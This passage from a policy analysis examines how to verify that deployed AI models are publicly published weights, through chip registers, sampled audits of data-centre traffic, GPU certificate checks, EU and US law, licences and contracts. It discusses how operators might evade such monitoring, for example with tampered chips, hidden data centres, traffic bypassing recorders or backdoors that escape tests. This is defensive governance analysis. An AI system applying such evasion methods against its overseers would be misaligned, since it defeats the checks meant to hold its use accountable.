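Aarne and Petrie argue that a register of chips would be unnecessary only if every device were perfectly tamper-proof, the mechanism blocked every violation, and chips without the mechanism were not a concern. They don't expect these conditions to hold when governments first rely on such a system. They propose a census of existing chips, based largely on manufacturers' records, followed by random inspections of chips, data centres, chip factories and the machines that make chips. Chips that report their own location, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes, would help inspectors keep the register up to date.

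Aarne and Petrie expect a census to find most of the chips fairly easily, because a few companies own the vast majority and keep them in large data centres. Proving that no government has a secret data centre would be much harder. They expect intelligence agencies to look for such sites, for example by examining satellite images for unexplained buildings.

Small gaps matter more for using a model than for training one. If a country has a million AI chips and the census finds 99.9% of them, 1,000 are missing. That is far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time, but they would fill 125 eight-chip servers, and one or two such servers can run a model the size of Kimi K2. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie say that breaking rules on development would take a large number of tampered chips, while a few would be enough to break rules on deployment or fine-tuning.

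Testing new chips has a similar limit. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly examining one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a batch contains 1,000 compromised chips, the chance of examining at least one of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 100 compromised chips, the chance is under 10%.

A publication rule with a good census could therefore provide strong evidence that nobody is secretly training a very large model, but much weaker evidence that nobody is using a secret model, particularly one trained before the rule took effect or stolen from its developer.

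### Checking afterwards instead of refusing

Cankaya's system doesn't block anything. It records what a data centre does and lets inspectors check random samples later, to find out whether the operator ran only approved models:

1. A simple device on the data centre's network link hashes all the traffic. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
2. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre, with no outside connection except a few controlled links.
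3. The operator, the inspector and a third party each supply some of these computers. Each set reruns the recorded request on the model that the operator says it used.
4. The computers compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the inspector learns only that the sample passed.

If a secret model wrote an answer, rerunning the request on a published model should give a different result. If an operator used a secret model for one request in 10,000, the inspector would need about 46,000 random samples for a 99% chance of catching at least one. That is feasible because Cankaya expects an automatic process that screens millions of pieces of work a day. Published models also make inspection simpler, since the inspector already has the weights and only the customers' data has to stay secret.

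The system is meant to work with existing chips and to cost less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. A mistake would lead to an investigation instead of shutting down a service. However, the inspector finds a violation only after it has happened. Cankaya therefore assumes that cheats want to remain undetected, and that they will be deterred if the probability of detection times what they would lose if caught is greater than what they hope to gain. A government that no longer cares about being caught could stop cooperating. The data centre also needs guards, sensors and inspections to make sure that no traffic bypasses the recording device, and the system doesn't cover data centres that the inspector doesn't know of.

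Cankaya argues strongly against trying to build complex chips that rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no parts and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

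This is a serious problem for Verified Open Weights, at least between countries, because the scheme depends on everyone trusting the chip that refuses. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. Cankaya also relies on separate machines that check one another, but keeps them outside the AI chips, where each side can supply its own. Cankaya's design seems more realistic for rival states, although it is a working draft and several of its parts have not been built yet.

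### The reverse proposal

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, an online post, proposes nearly the same mechanism for the opposite purpose. A GPU would refuse to load a model without a certificate showing that the model meets a safety standard. The post compares these certificates to the ones websites use.

According to the post, nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, so it suggests checking that a model has not been altered. Developers usually train some safeguards into the models they release, so the GPU would run the original and refuse altered versions, which might have lost those safeguards. To spare researchers and hobbyists, the rule could apply only to models above a certain level of danger.

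The two schemes would treat the same models quite differently:

| Model | Verified Open Weights | Reverse proposal |
|---|---|---|
| An original open model | Runs | Runs |
| A published version with its safeguards removed | Runs | Refused |
| A harmless private fine-tune of a powerful model | Refused | Refused |
| A company's secret model | Refused | Presumably runs, with a certificate |

Quantised copies would complicate either scheme. Verified Open Weights could accept a quantised copy as soon as its maker published it. Under the reverse proposal, someone would have to certify each copy, perhaps by rebuilding it from the original.

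The post proposes putting the check in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for its GPUs. People can modify or replace software more easily than firmware, which many chips accept only with the manufacturer's signature. A commenter suggested building the check into the chip, as Apple does to keep unapproved software off iPhones. The writer has made a proof of concept with AMD's secure hardware, and considers the commercial side a bigger obstacle than the technology. NVIDIA has little reason to limit which models its customers can run, and would have just as little reason to adopt Verified Open Weights.

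### The wider dispute over open weights

Companies and governments have mostly argued about whether to allow developers to publish powerful models, not whether to require it. The argument intensified in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributed this to Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that nearly matched the best American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that developers of closed models stand to benefit if open ones face more scrutiny.

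Two days after that report, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure", a phrase andrekramermsc also uses. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including OpenAI, which signed late; Anthropic did not sign.

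The letter supports Verified Open Weights less than the shared phrase suggests. Its signatories ask the government not to restrict open models prematurely, but they don't ask for a ban on closed ones. Some signatories, such as OpenAI, sell access to models whose weights they keep secret. Unless the rule exempted existing models, these companies would have to publish the weights or stop selling access on the day it took effect.

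Anthropic replied on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian state trains in secret for its army and security services. Verified Open Weights responds to a similar fear, but Amodei instead proposes keeping advanced chips away from such states and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A publication rule would do little about that danger unless the state accepted the special chips and let inspectors count them.

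### Should publication be compulsory?

Amodei points out that developers can't withdraw weights after release, and can hardly monitor their use or add safeguards. He worries most about biology, where an attacker with a capable model might work quickly while a defence takes years. The industry letter accepts that developers can't control released weights, but argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. That argument is more convincing for software, which people can often repair quickly, than for a new virus.

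Compulsory publication would also remove a safety margin that exists today. The blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones. The post, which is neutral on banning open models, predicts that this delay would give people time to prepare for dangerous abilities before everyone has them. Under Verified Open Weights there would be no delay, because a model would have to be public before anyone could use it. The rule could let developers keep a model private for its first six months, but that would permit the secret models it is meant to prevent, when they are furthest ahead of other models.

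Andrekramermsc answers that "publicly accessible" need not mean equally accessible to everyone, and that other safeguards could remain. This might mean giving the weights only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is more restrictive, giving vetted organisations early use of its cybersecurity models but not the weights, according to The Next Web. Vetting would reduce the danger, but a stranger could no longer download the model, so the availability claim would be false. The public would again have to trust whoever did the vetting.

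Another objection came from the writer of the reverse proposal, who argued that closed models are generally safer because their developers can watch for misuse. For example, Anthropic detected a cyber-espionage campaign whose organisers had split the work into innocent-looking tasks. The model couldn't recognise the plan from any one task, but the company saw the pattern across many sessions. Nobody could have seen that pattern if the attackers had run an open model on their own machines.

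This is good evidence that closed services can catch some customers who misuse their models. It doesn't help when the company itself, or a government that controls it, misuses the model, which is the case Verified Open Weights is about. Publishing a model makes it harder for its owner to have a secret advantage but easier for everyone else to misuse it, so the choice depends largely on which danger seems worse.

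People may also expect too much from seeing the weights. As the industry letter says, openness lets many researchers examine a model and find its vulnerabilities, but a trillion numbers are hard to interpret. Liu and Tsai's statistical tests failed to detect their edit to a single word, even with an honest copy for comparison, and a new model has no honest copy. Outsiders can test a published model for as long as they like, but a hidden backdoor could escape all their tests, and the chip would still run the model.

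Finally, somebody has to control the approvals, and andrekramermsc's complaint about licensing applies to them too. Confirming that a model is public leaves less room for favouritism than deciding whether it is safe, because the approvers only have to download some files and compare a digest, and anyone can repeat the test. A developer whose model they wrongly refused could prove the mistake publicly within a day, but the chip would still refuse to run the model without a valid signature.

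Whoever can change the rule has the greater power. Chips that accept only published models could, after an update, accept only models that a government likes, and the reverse proposal shows how small the technical difference is. Aarne and Petrie warn that a group of states with enough votes could slow down the chips or models that a rival depends on. They would give each major power a veto over new rules, but let a majority extend existing ones so that no single state could halt everything by refusing to sign. They also consider building permanent limits on future rules into the chips, but are not sure that this is technically feasible. They add that nobody could repair a security flaw in a permanent part without the cooperation of the chips' owners.

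Aarne and Petrie think governments are unlikely to accept anything like flexHEG until they believe AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons technology. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to install such chips, but probably not to make every powerful model public.

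## How would such checks bind developers and operators?

A failed check has no consequences unless a law, licence or contract imposes some. Its terms have to state who must publish which files and by what date, what evidence counts, who judges it, and what happens to anyone who fails to comply. If the terms said only that "models must be open", nobody would know whether one failed download was enough to show a breach, who should hear the complaint, or how long the developer had to fix the problem.

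Developers and operators also need separate duties, because either can fail while the other complies. For example, if a developer deletes its files, an operator that has changed nothing is then running an unavailable model. A developer's duty to publish involves identity, listing, availability and sufficiency. An operator's duty to run only published models involves use, and also exclusivity if the duty covers all of the operator's machines.

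The main existing rules about openness impose neither duty. They give developers some advantage, such as less paperwork, if they choose to publish.

### The European exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Most of its duties for these models apply to the provider, roughly the company that develops a model and first offers it in the EU. Article 53(2) removes some of these duties if the model is "released under a free and open-source licence" and its weights, architecture and usage information are "made publicly available".

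According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider no longer has to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and a provider outside the EU no longer has to appoint a representative there. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Models with "systemic risk" get no exemption. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, so the exemption does not cover the most powerful open models.

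Under the guidelines, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Non-commercial licences fail this test, as do those that require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's LLaMa of 2023, whose licence restricted commercial reuse, would not have qualified.

The guidelines also allow a developer to use a login gate to verify users for safety reasons, if it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. But if users must provide personal data for any purpose other than security, the Commission treats this like charging a price. A developer whose login gate passed email addresses to a sales team could therefore lose its exemption, even if the download was free. Offering a model through an open repository does not in itself count as charging for it, according to the European Commission's *Recital 103*.

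As written, the tests for availability and sufficiency are fairly demanding. The developer must publish the files in a form that lets people use and modify the model, along with the technical means to build it into other systems, including its configuration where applicable, so a missing input template could be a legal defect as well as a practical problem. But the exemption doesn't require a digest, log entry, test download or attestation, and the guidelines don't specify how long the files must stay online.

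According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The office can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrections and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, up to 3% of that turnover. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

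The office prefers to start with technical discussions. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office expects to use its formal powers when these discussions are not enough. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that amendments effective 27 July 2026 give the office sole responsibility for AI systems built on the provider's own model. The office can therefore examine both a company's chatbot and the model behind it.

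These powers could support a technical check even though Article 53(2) doesn't require one. The office could ask a developer for the digest of the weights behind its API and compare it with the digest of the public download. Wilson Sonsini warns that failing to give accurate information can lead to a fine, so a developer that gave a false digest would risk one. Companies that build on a model can also lodge a reasoned complaint, and signed reports from several auditors that their downloads failed would be good evidence for it.

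Even so, a developer that loses the exemption only has to do the paperwork it had been excused from. Article 53(2) would not force it to publish its weights.

### What counts as published in American export law

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which technologies companies need a licence to export. Its rules do not apply to most published software. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for instance on a public website.

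This test differs from the European one in several ways. A paid subscription counts if anyone can buy it. The test doesn't require instructions or configuration, so it covers availability but not sufficiency. A non-commercial licence that lets people pass copies on might also satisfy it. The French open-source consultancy inno3 reads "published" more strictly, as complete, freely accessible and without prior access control, but the regulation doesn't mention completeness.

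American law comes closest to a listing requirement in its rules on encryption. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* requires anyone who publishes source code with "non-standard cryptography" to email officials the code's internet address or a copy. The publisher must send a new notice if the address changes, but not if the code at that address changes. Officials therefore know where the code is, but have no record of what it contained on a given day. A similar notice for AI models could include a 32-byte digest to identify the exact weights published.

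The government went further in January 2025, when BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a licence requirement for exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if their training had used more than 10²⁶ operations. A closed model could therefore become exempt because another company had published the weights of a better one. Checking that exemption would have required confirming that the better model was public and comparing the two models' abilities.

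On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded. But a year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not completed the steps to rescind it. The office's report, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), concludes that the rule was still legally in effect but unenforced. The separate general exclusion for published software remained in force in August 2026.

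A newer American policy also depends on openness. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the government's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. The White House doesn't plan to release the text, so a developer can't tell from it whether a model with a login gate or a restrictive licence would count as open-weight.

### The Open Source AI Definition

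The Open Source AI Definition sets the strictest standard for what counts as a sufficient release, since it covers the training code and a detailed description of the data as well as the weights. The Open Source Initiative explains that open-source software has always combined a legal element, the licence, with an access element, the source code. This works because whoever releases a program usually has the right to license all of it. But AI developers often train on material that belongs to other people, so they can't always release the data.

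The definition binds a developer only if a law, tender or grant refers to it. A tender that did so would still have to specify how the buyer would check compliance.

| Rule | What must be public | Claims it covers | Technical evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU exemption | Weights, architecture and usage information, under a free licence | Availability and much of sufficiency | None |
| US "published" exclusion | The software or technology itself | Availability | None |
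| US encryption notice | Source code with non-standard cryptography | Availability and a weak form of listing | An internet address or a copy |
| US rule of January 2025, unenforced | The weights | Availability | None |
| Open Source AI Definition | Weights, code, training code and a description of the data | Availability and sufficiency | None |

None of these rules requires a developer to use the model it releases, or to use only that model. A developer could follow them all for one model and serve its customers a different one, although the second model would not have the first one's legal advantages.

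### Licences that apply to online services

Software licensing offers a better precedent for the operator's duty. A "copyleft" licence lets people change and share a program, provided they share their version on the same terms. Under an ordinary copyleft licence, this condition applies only when someone distributes copies, so a company that only runs its changed version on its own server can keep the changes secret.

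The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) closes this gap. Section 13 requires a company that modifies the program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the modified source code. A similar clause for weights would require a company that serves a fine-tune to offer its users the new weights or the delta. If Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2.5 on such terms, Cursor would have had to offer Composer's weights to everyone who used it. The duty would be only to users, but any user could then publish the files.

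Copyleft licences were written for ordinary programs, and it isn't clear how far they cover weights. inno3's *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses* compares weights to a compiled program: they determine what the software does, but people can't easily modify them without the code and data behind them. The note is a statement that the owners of a program can attach to an existing licence. It declares that they consider any model built into the program to be part of the program. Anyone who distributes the program would then have to supply:

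- the architecture and the trained weights;
- the code and settings for training and evaluation;
- the training data, or a description good enough for a skilled person to assemble an equivalent dataset;
- instructions for retraining or replacing the model.

The note was still a draft in June 2026. It doesn't change the licence, which prevails if the two conflict, and inno3 accepts that a judge could disagree with the owners' reading. inno3 compares the note to a statement accompanying the Linux kernel, which says that ordinary programs running on Linux need not adopt the kernel's licence. Companies have relied on that statement for thirty years without a court ruling on it. But they have a stronger motive to contest the note, because under its interpretation they have more obligations, whereas under the Linux statement they have none.

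Under the note, a model that the program calls through a public API counts as a separate work, so a company might avoid the duty by moving its model to another server.

Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, in *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, instead propose a licence based on training data, which would extend copyleft from open-source code to any generative model trained on it. This could affect many models. inno3 cites a study of training datasets that examined 171 million comments at the start of code files and found strong copyleft licences in about 16 million, or 9%. But no court has decided whether a model trained on such code legally derives from it. inno3 also objects that the proposal might break the open-source licensing principle that a licence should not impose conditions on other, independent works.

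Some licences already cover online services, such as the Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0*, a copyleft licence with special requirements for anyone who gives users access over a network. Sharing conditions can also be compatible with the EU exemption, because the European Commission accepts licences that require people to release their modifications on the same terms. But its example of such a condition applies when someone distributes the model, so a condition triggered by online use is less certain to pass.

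All these licences are hard to enforce, because the owner of the rights has to discover the breach and then go to court, and an outsider can't see which weights a server is running. A licence could require every operator to publish the digest of the weights it serves and to provide either an attestation or the seeds and prompts for reruns. The owner could then check compliance without first winning a court order for access to the operator's machines.

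### Cloud contracts and public supercomputers

Many operators rent their GPUs, which gives the cloud company some power over them. A rental contract could allow only models whose digests are in a public log. The tenant's enclave would report the digest of the weights it had loaded, so the cloud company could check compliance without reading anyone's data. A tenant that broke the rule could lose its machines within hours, whereas a licence dispute can take years. But cloud companies earn money from tenants with secret models, so few would adopt such terms unless a regulator or large customer insisted.

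Regulators have already tried to give cloud companies a role of this kind. The unenforced American rule, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, lists warning signs for exporters. One is a request for computing services to help train a model with controlled weights for a company that is based in certain countries or has a parent company there.

Public bodies that pay for training have more direct influence. The winners of the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge shared €1 million and 8 million GPU hours on two public supercomputers, according to LUMI, which runs one of them. CORDIS reports that they had to either release their models under an open-source licence that allowed only non-commercial use or publish their findings. A winner could therefore meet the condition without releasing any weights. A winner that released weights for non-commercial use only would not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption,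 because the EU's own guidelines do not recognise such a licence as open source.

The next competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which EuroHPC JU (2026) dates to 13 February 2026, was more demanding. It required a model with at least 400 billion weights and compliance with open-science principles, including open weights (CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge*). It offered a single winner up to 2.5% of the capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for a year, according to the European Commission. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)).

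A funder of this kind could verify the release more easily than anyone else, because the training runs on its own machines. The supercomputing centre could hash the final checkpoint before the developer took it away, and enter the digest in a public log. An independent tester could then download the released weights and check them against that digest. At 16 bits per weight, a 400-billion-weight model takes up 800 GB, which would take about 1 hour 47 minutes to download at 1 Gbit/s. Under the grant agreement, the funder could hold back part of the money until the tester had also run the model.

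The developer might then fine-tune the model elsewhere and sell access to the improved version. The agreement would therefore have to specify whether the duty covers only the model trained with public money or later versions too.

### One model, three companies

Public buyers could write similar conditions into their contracts. Suppose a hospital network wants an AI service to draft letters to patients and will accept only public models. Its contract names an independent tester and requires the files to be in a public log and available from the first day of service until two years after the contract ends.

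A developer releases a model with 100 billion weights (200 GB). A hosting company serves a 4-bit copy, which takes up a little over 50 GB. A third company has fine-tuned the model on old letters and serves the result without publishing it.

| | Duty | Evidence | Likely false alarm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publish everything needed to run the model, and keep it online | Signed reports from three testers who downloaded and ran it | A hub is down, or blocks one tester's network | Restore the files or name a working mirror within seven days |
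| Host of the quantised copy | Serve only a copy that others can derive from the published model | A signed manifest, an independent rebuild and an attestation of the root | The rebuild differs because of a compiler setting | Supply the missing setting, or make a new copy with a recorded recipe |
| Company with the private fine-tune | Publish the delta or stop serving the model | Base plus delta gives the weights in the attestation | The company merged an adapter at another precision | Publish the exact delta, or go back to the public base |

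The developer's compliance is the easiest to judge, since any tester can repeat the download. One failed attempt proves little, so the contract should require failures from several networks before the seven days begin.

The host could also publish its 4-bit file, but that would not replace the rebuild. If the host's software can't reproduce the file exactly, the buyer has to choose between a copy of uncertain origin and a new one that the host makes with better records.

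If the company with the fine-tune never published the delta, it has no innocent explanation. It may still have a good reason for withholding it, because a model trained on patients' letters can sometimes repeat parts of them. If the company can't publish the delta safely, it has to retrain on invented letters or use the public base. The hospitals could grant an exception, but they should then describe the model as privately inspected, not public.

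Without the contract, much of this would fall outside the AI Act. The developer is the provider, but the host probably isn't one, because it has done very little training. The European Commission suggests treating a company that modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the developer trained a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, it used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning that model on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1/3,300 of the threshold.

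The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive burdens. The threshold is reasonable for a rule about documentation, but it would not work for a rule about publication, because the fine-tune might behave quite differently from the base and the hospitals would be relying on weights that nobody outside the company could examine.

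### False alarms and penalties

A good test can still flag more honest companies than dishonest ones if few are cheating. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's statistical test, which compares a service's answers with those of a local copy, had a median detection rate of 77.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If a regulator used it on 1,000 hosts, 20 of which were cheating, it would flag about 15 cheaters and 49 honest hosts, so only about a quarter of the flagged hosts would be cheating.

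Retesting every flagged host would help if the errors were due to chance. About 12 cheats and two or three honest hosts would then fail twice. But a host with the wrong input template would fail every time, so repeated failure doesn't distinguish a mistake from fraud. A host that fails a statistical test should therefore be asked for stronger evidence, such as an attestation or the seeds for a rerun, and penalized only if it can't or won't provide it.

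The order of the remedies should depend on which mistakes people can undo. A buyer that wrongly suspends a payment can pay it later with interest, but a regulator that wrongly forces a company to publish its weights can't make them secret again. Companies should therefore be able to appeal before they have to publish, while a temporary suspension of payment could take effect at once.

Penalties also have to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If a host saves €200,000 a year by serving a cheaper model, and random checks have a 20% chance of catching the host, a penalty below €1 million leaves cheating profitable on average. More frequent checks would allow a smaller penalty, which is fairer to a wrongly accused company.

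### When files disappear or the law forbids publication

Auditors can detect that a file has been removed, but the rule has to specify whether it must stay available. The American exclusion applies once software "has been made available", which suggests that deleting the files later would not bring them back under export control. The European wording is less clear about timing. A rule meant to keep models open to inspection should set how long the files must stay available, for example until two years after all sales of access to the model end. It could also require the developer to deposit copies with two independent archives before the model enters the log. An open licence already lets anyone keep and share such copies.

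Some deletions are lawful or even required. For example, a court might order a developer to remove a model that reveals personal data. The log can keep the model's digest, since nobody can recover the data from it, and add an entry with the date of the removal and the authority that ordered it. Operators would then need time to change models, perhaps 30 days, unless the order required them to stop at once.

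Private training data raises a similar problem for rules that cover the source of a model. Under inno3's note, a developer that can't legally share some of its data must provide everything else and document exactly what is missing and why. This is a sensible compromise for sufficiency, but anyone checking compliance has to trust the developer's explanation unless an independent person can inspect the withheld material.

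Confidential inspection can also protect trade secrets. The AI Office, for instance, must keep confidential what it learns when it investigates a company. An official could confirm that a secret model is the one the company tested and that it is in use. But a rule that accepted this as proof of public availability would let companies keep their weights secret.

Security orders can prevent developers from complying with a duty to publish. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Tech Policy Press reported that the department later eased its block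 on Mythos.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the weights, so it is hard to call that access an export. The essay also mentions the exclusion for published software as a possible defence, though that exclusion seems unlikely to cover weights nobody could download.

If a law had required Anthropic to publish those weights, the company could not have obeyed both the law and the order. A publication rule therefore needs a clause on which prevails. If the security order does, the log should record that the government has suspended publication, so that people don't mistake the model for a public one. If the order arrives after publication, the government can use it to stop the official download and tell local operators to switch the model off, but, as Khawam notes, developers lose control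 of weights once they are public. The AI Office's power to recall a model has the same limit.

### Operators and developers in other countries

The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. Foreign providers normally have to appoint a representative there, but providers of open-source models are exempt. If the AI Office doubts that a foreign model is open, it may therefore have nobody within the EU to question. A publication rule could avoid this by requiring every developer to have a local contact, or by making local operators prove that the models they run are public.

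The EU already shifts responsibility in a related way. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the European market, a company that then builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes the provider, which gives regulators a company they can hold responsible. But an operator can't force a foreign developer to keep the model's files online, so the operator would have to host a public copy itself or be ready to change models.

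Conflicting national rules are harder to resolve. Suppose the United States ordered a developer to let only Americans download its weights. The weights would no longer be available to the public without restrictions, so the developer could not rely on the American exclusion for published software. It would probably lose the European exemption too, because the European Commission doesn't allow unfair discrimination by country of origin. A log used across borders should therefore record where a model is available, and each country could then decide how much access to require.

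### What small developers can afford

Publishing one model need not cost a small developer much. It can sign and hash 200 GB of files in less than an hour on an ordinary computer, and a public hub can handle the downloads. The three testers would transfer 600 GB in total if each downloaded the model. Their time probably costs more than the data, so a regulator or large buyer could pay for the testing and share the results publicly.

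Frequent updates are more of a burden, because a developer that published a full 200 GB copy every week would accumulate 10.4 TB in a year. Adapters or deltas would usually take up much less space, but none could go missing.

Fines could also be heavy for small companies. The AI Act caps them at €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 million could face a fine of up to seven and a half times that amount. The Commission considers the circumstances when it sets a fine, so the actual amount should be far lower, but a small developer can't be sure of this in advance.

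Heavy evidence requirements could discourage developers from releasing weights. The EU exemption saves them some documentation and, for developers based outside the EU, the cost of a representative. If they had to pay for attested servers or cryptographic proofs to qualify, they might prefer to do the paperwork and keep their weights private. The exemption should therefore require no more than a digest, a log entry and a successful download. Attestation would suit large operators better, because they already run the servers and can spread the cost over many customers.

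Such a size limit belongs in a law or a purchasing contract rather than in the model's licence. A licence that imposed extra conditions only on services above a certain number of users might count as restricting use by scale, and the model could then lose the European exemption.
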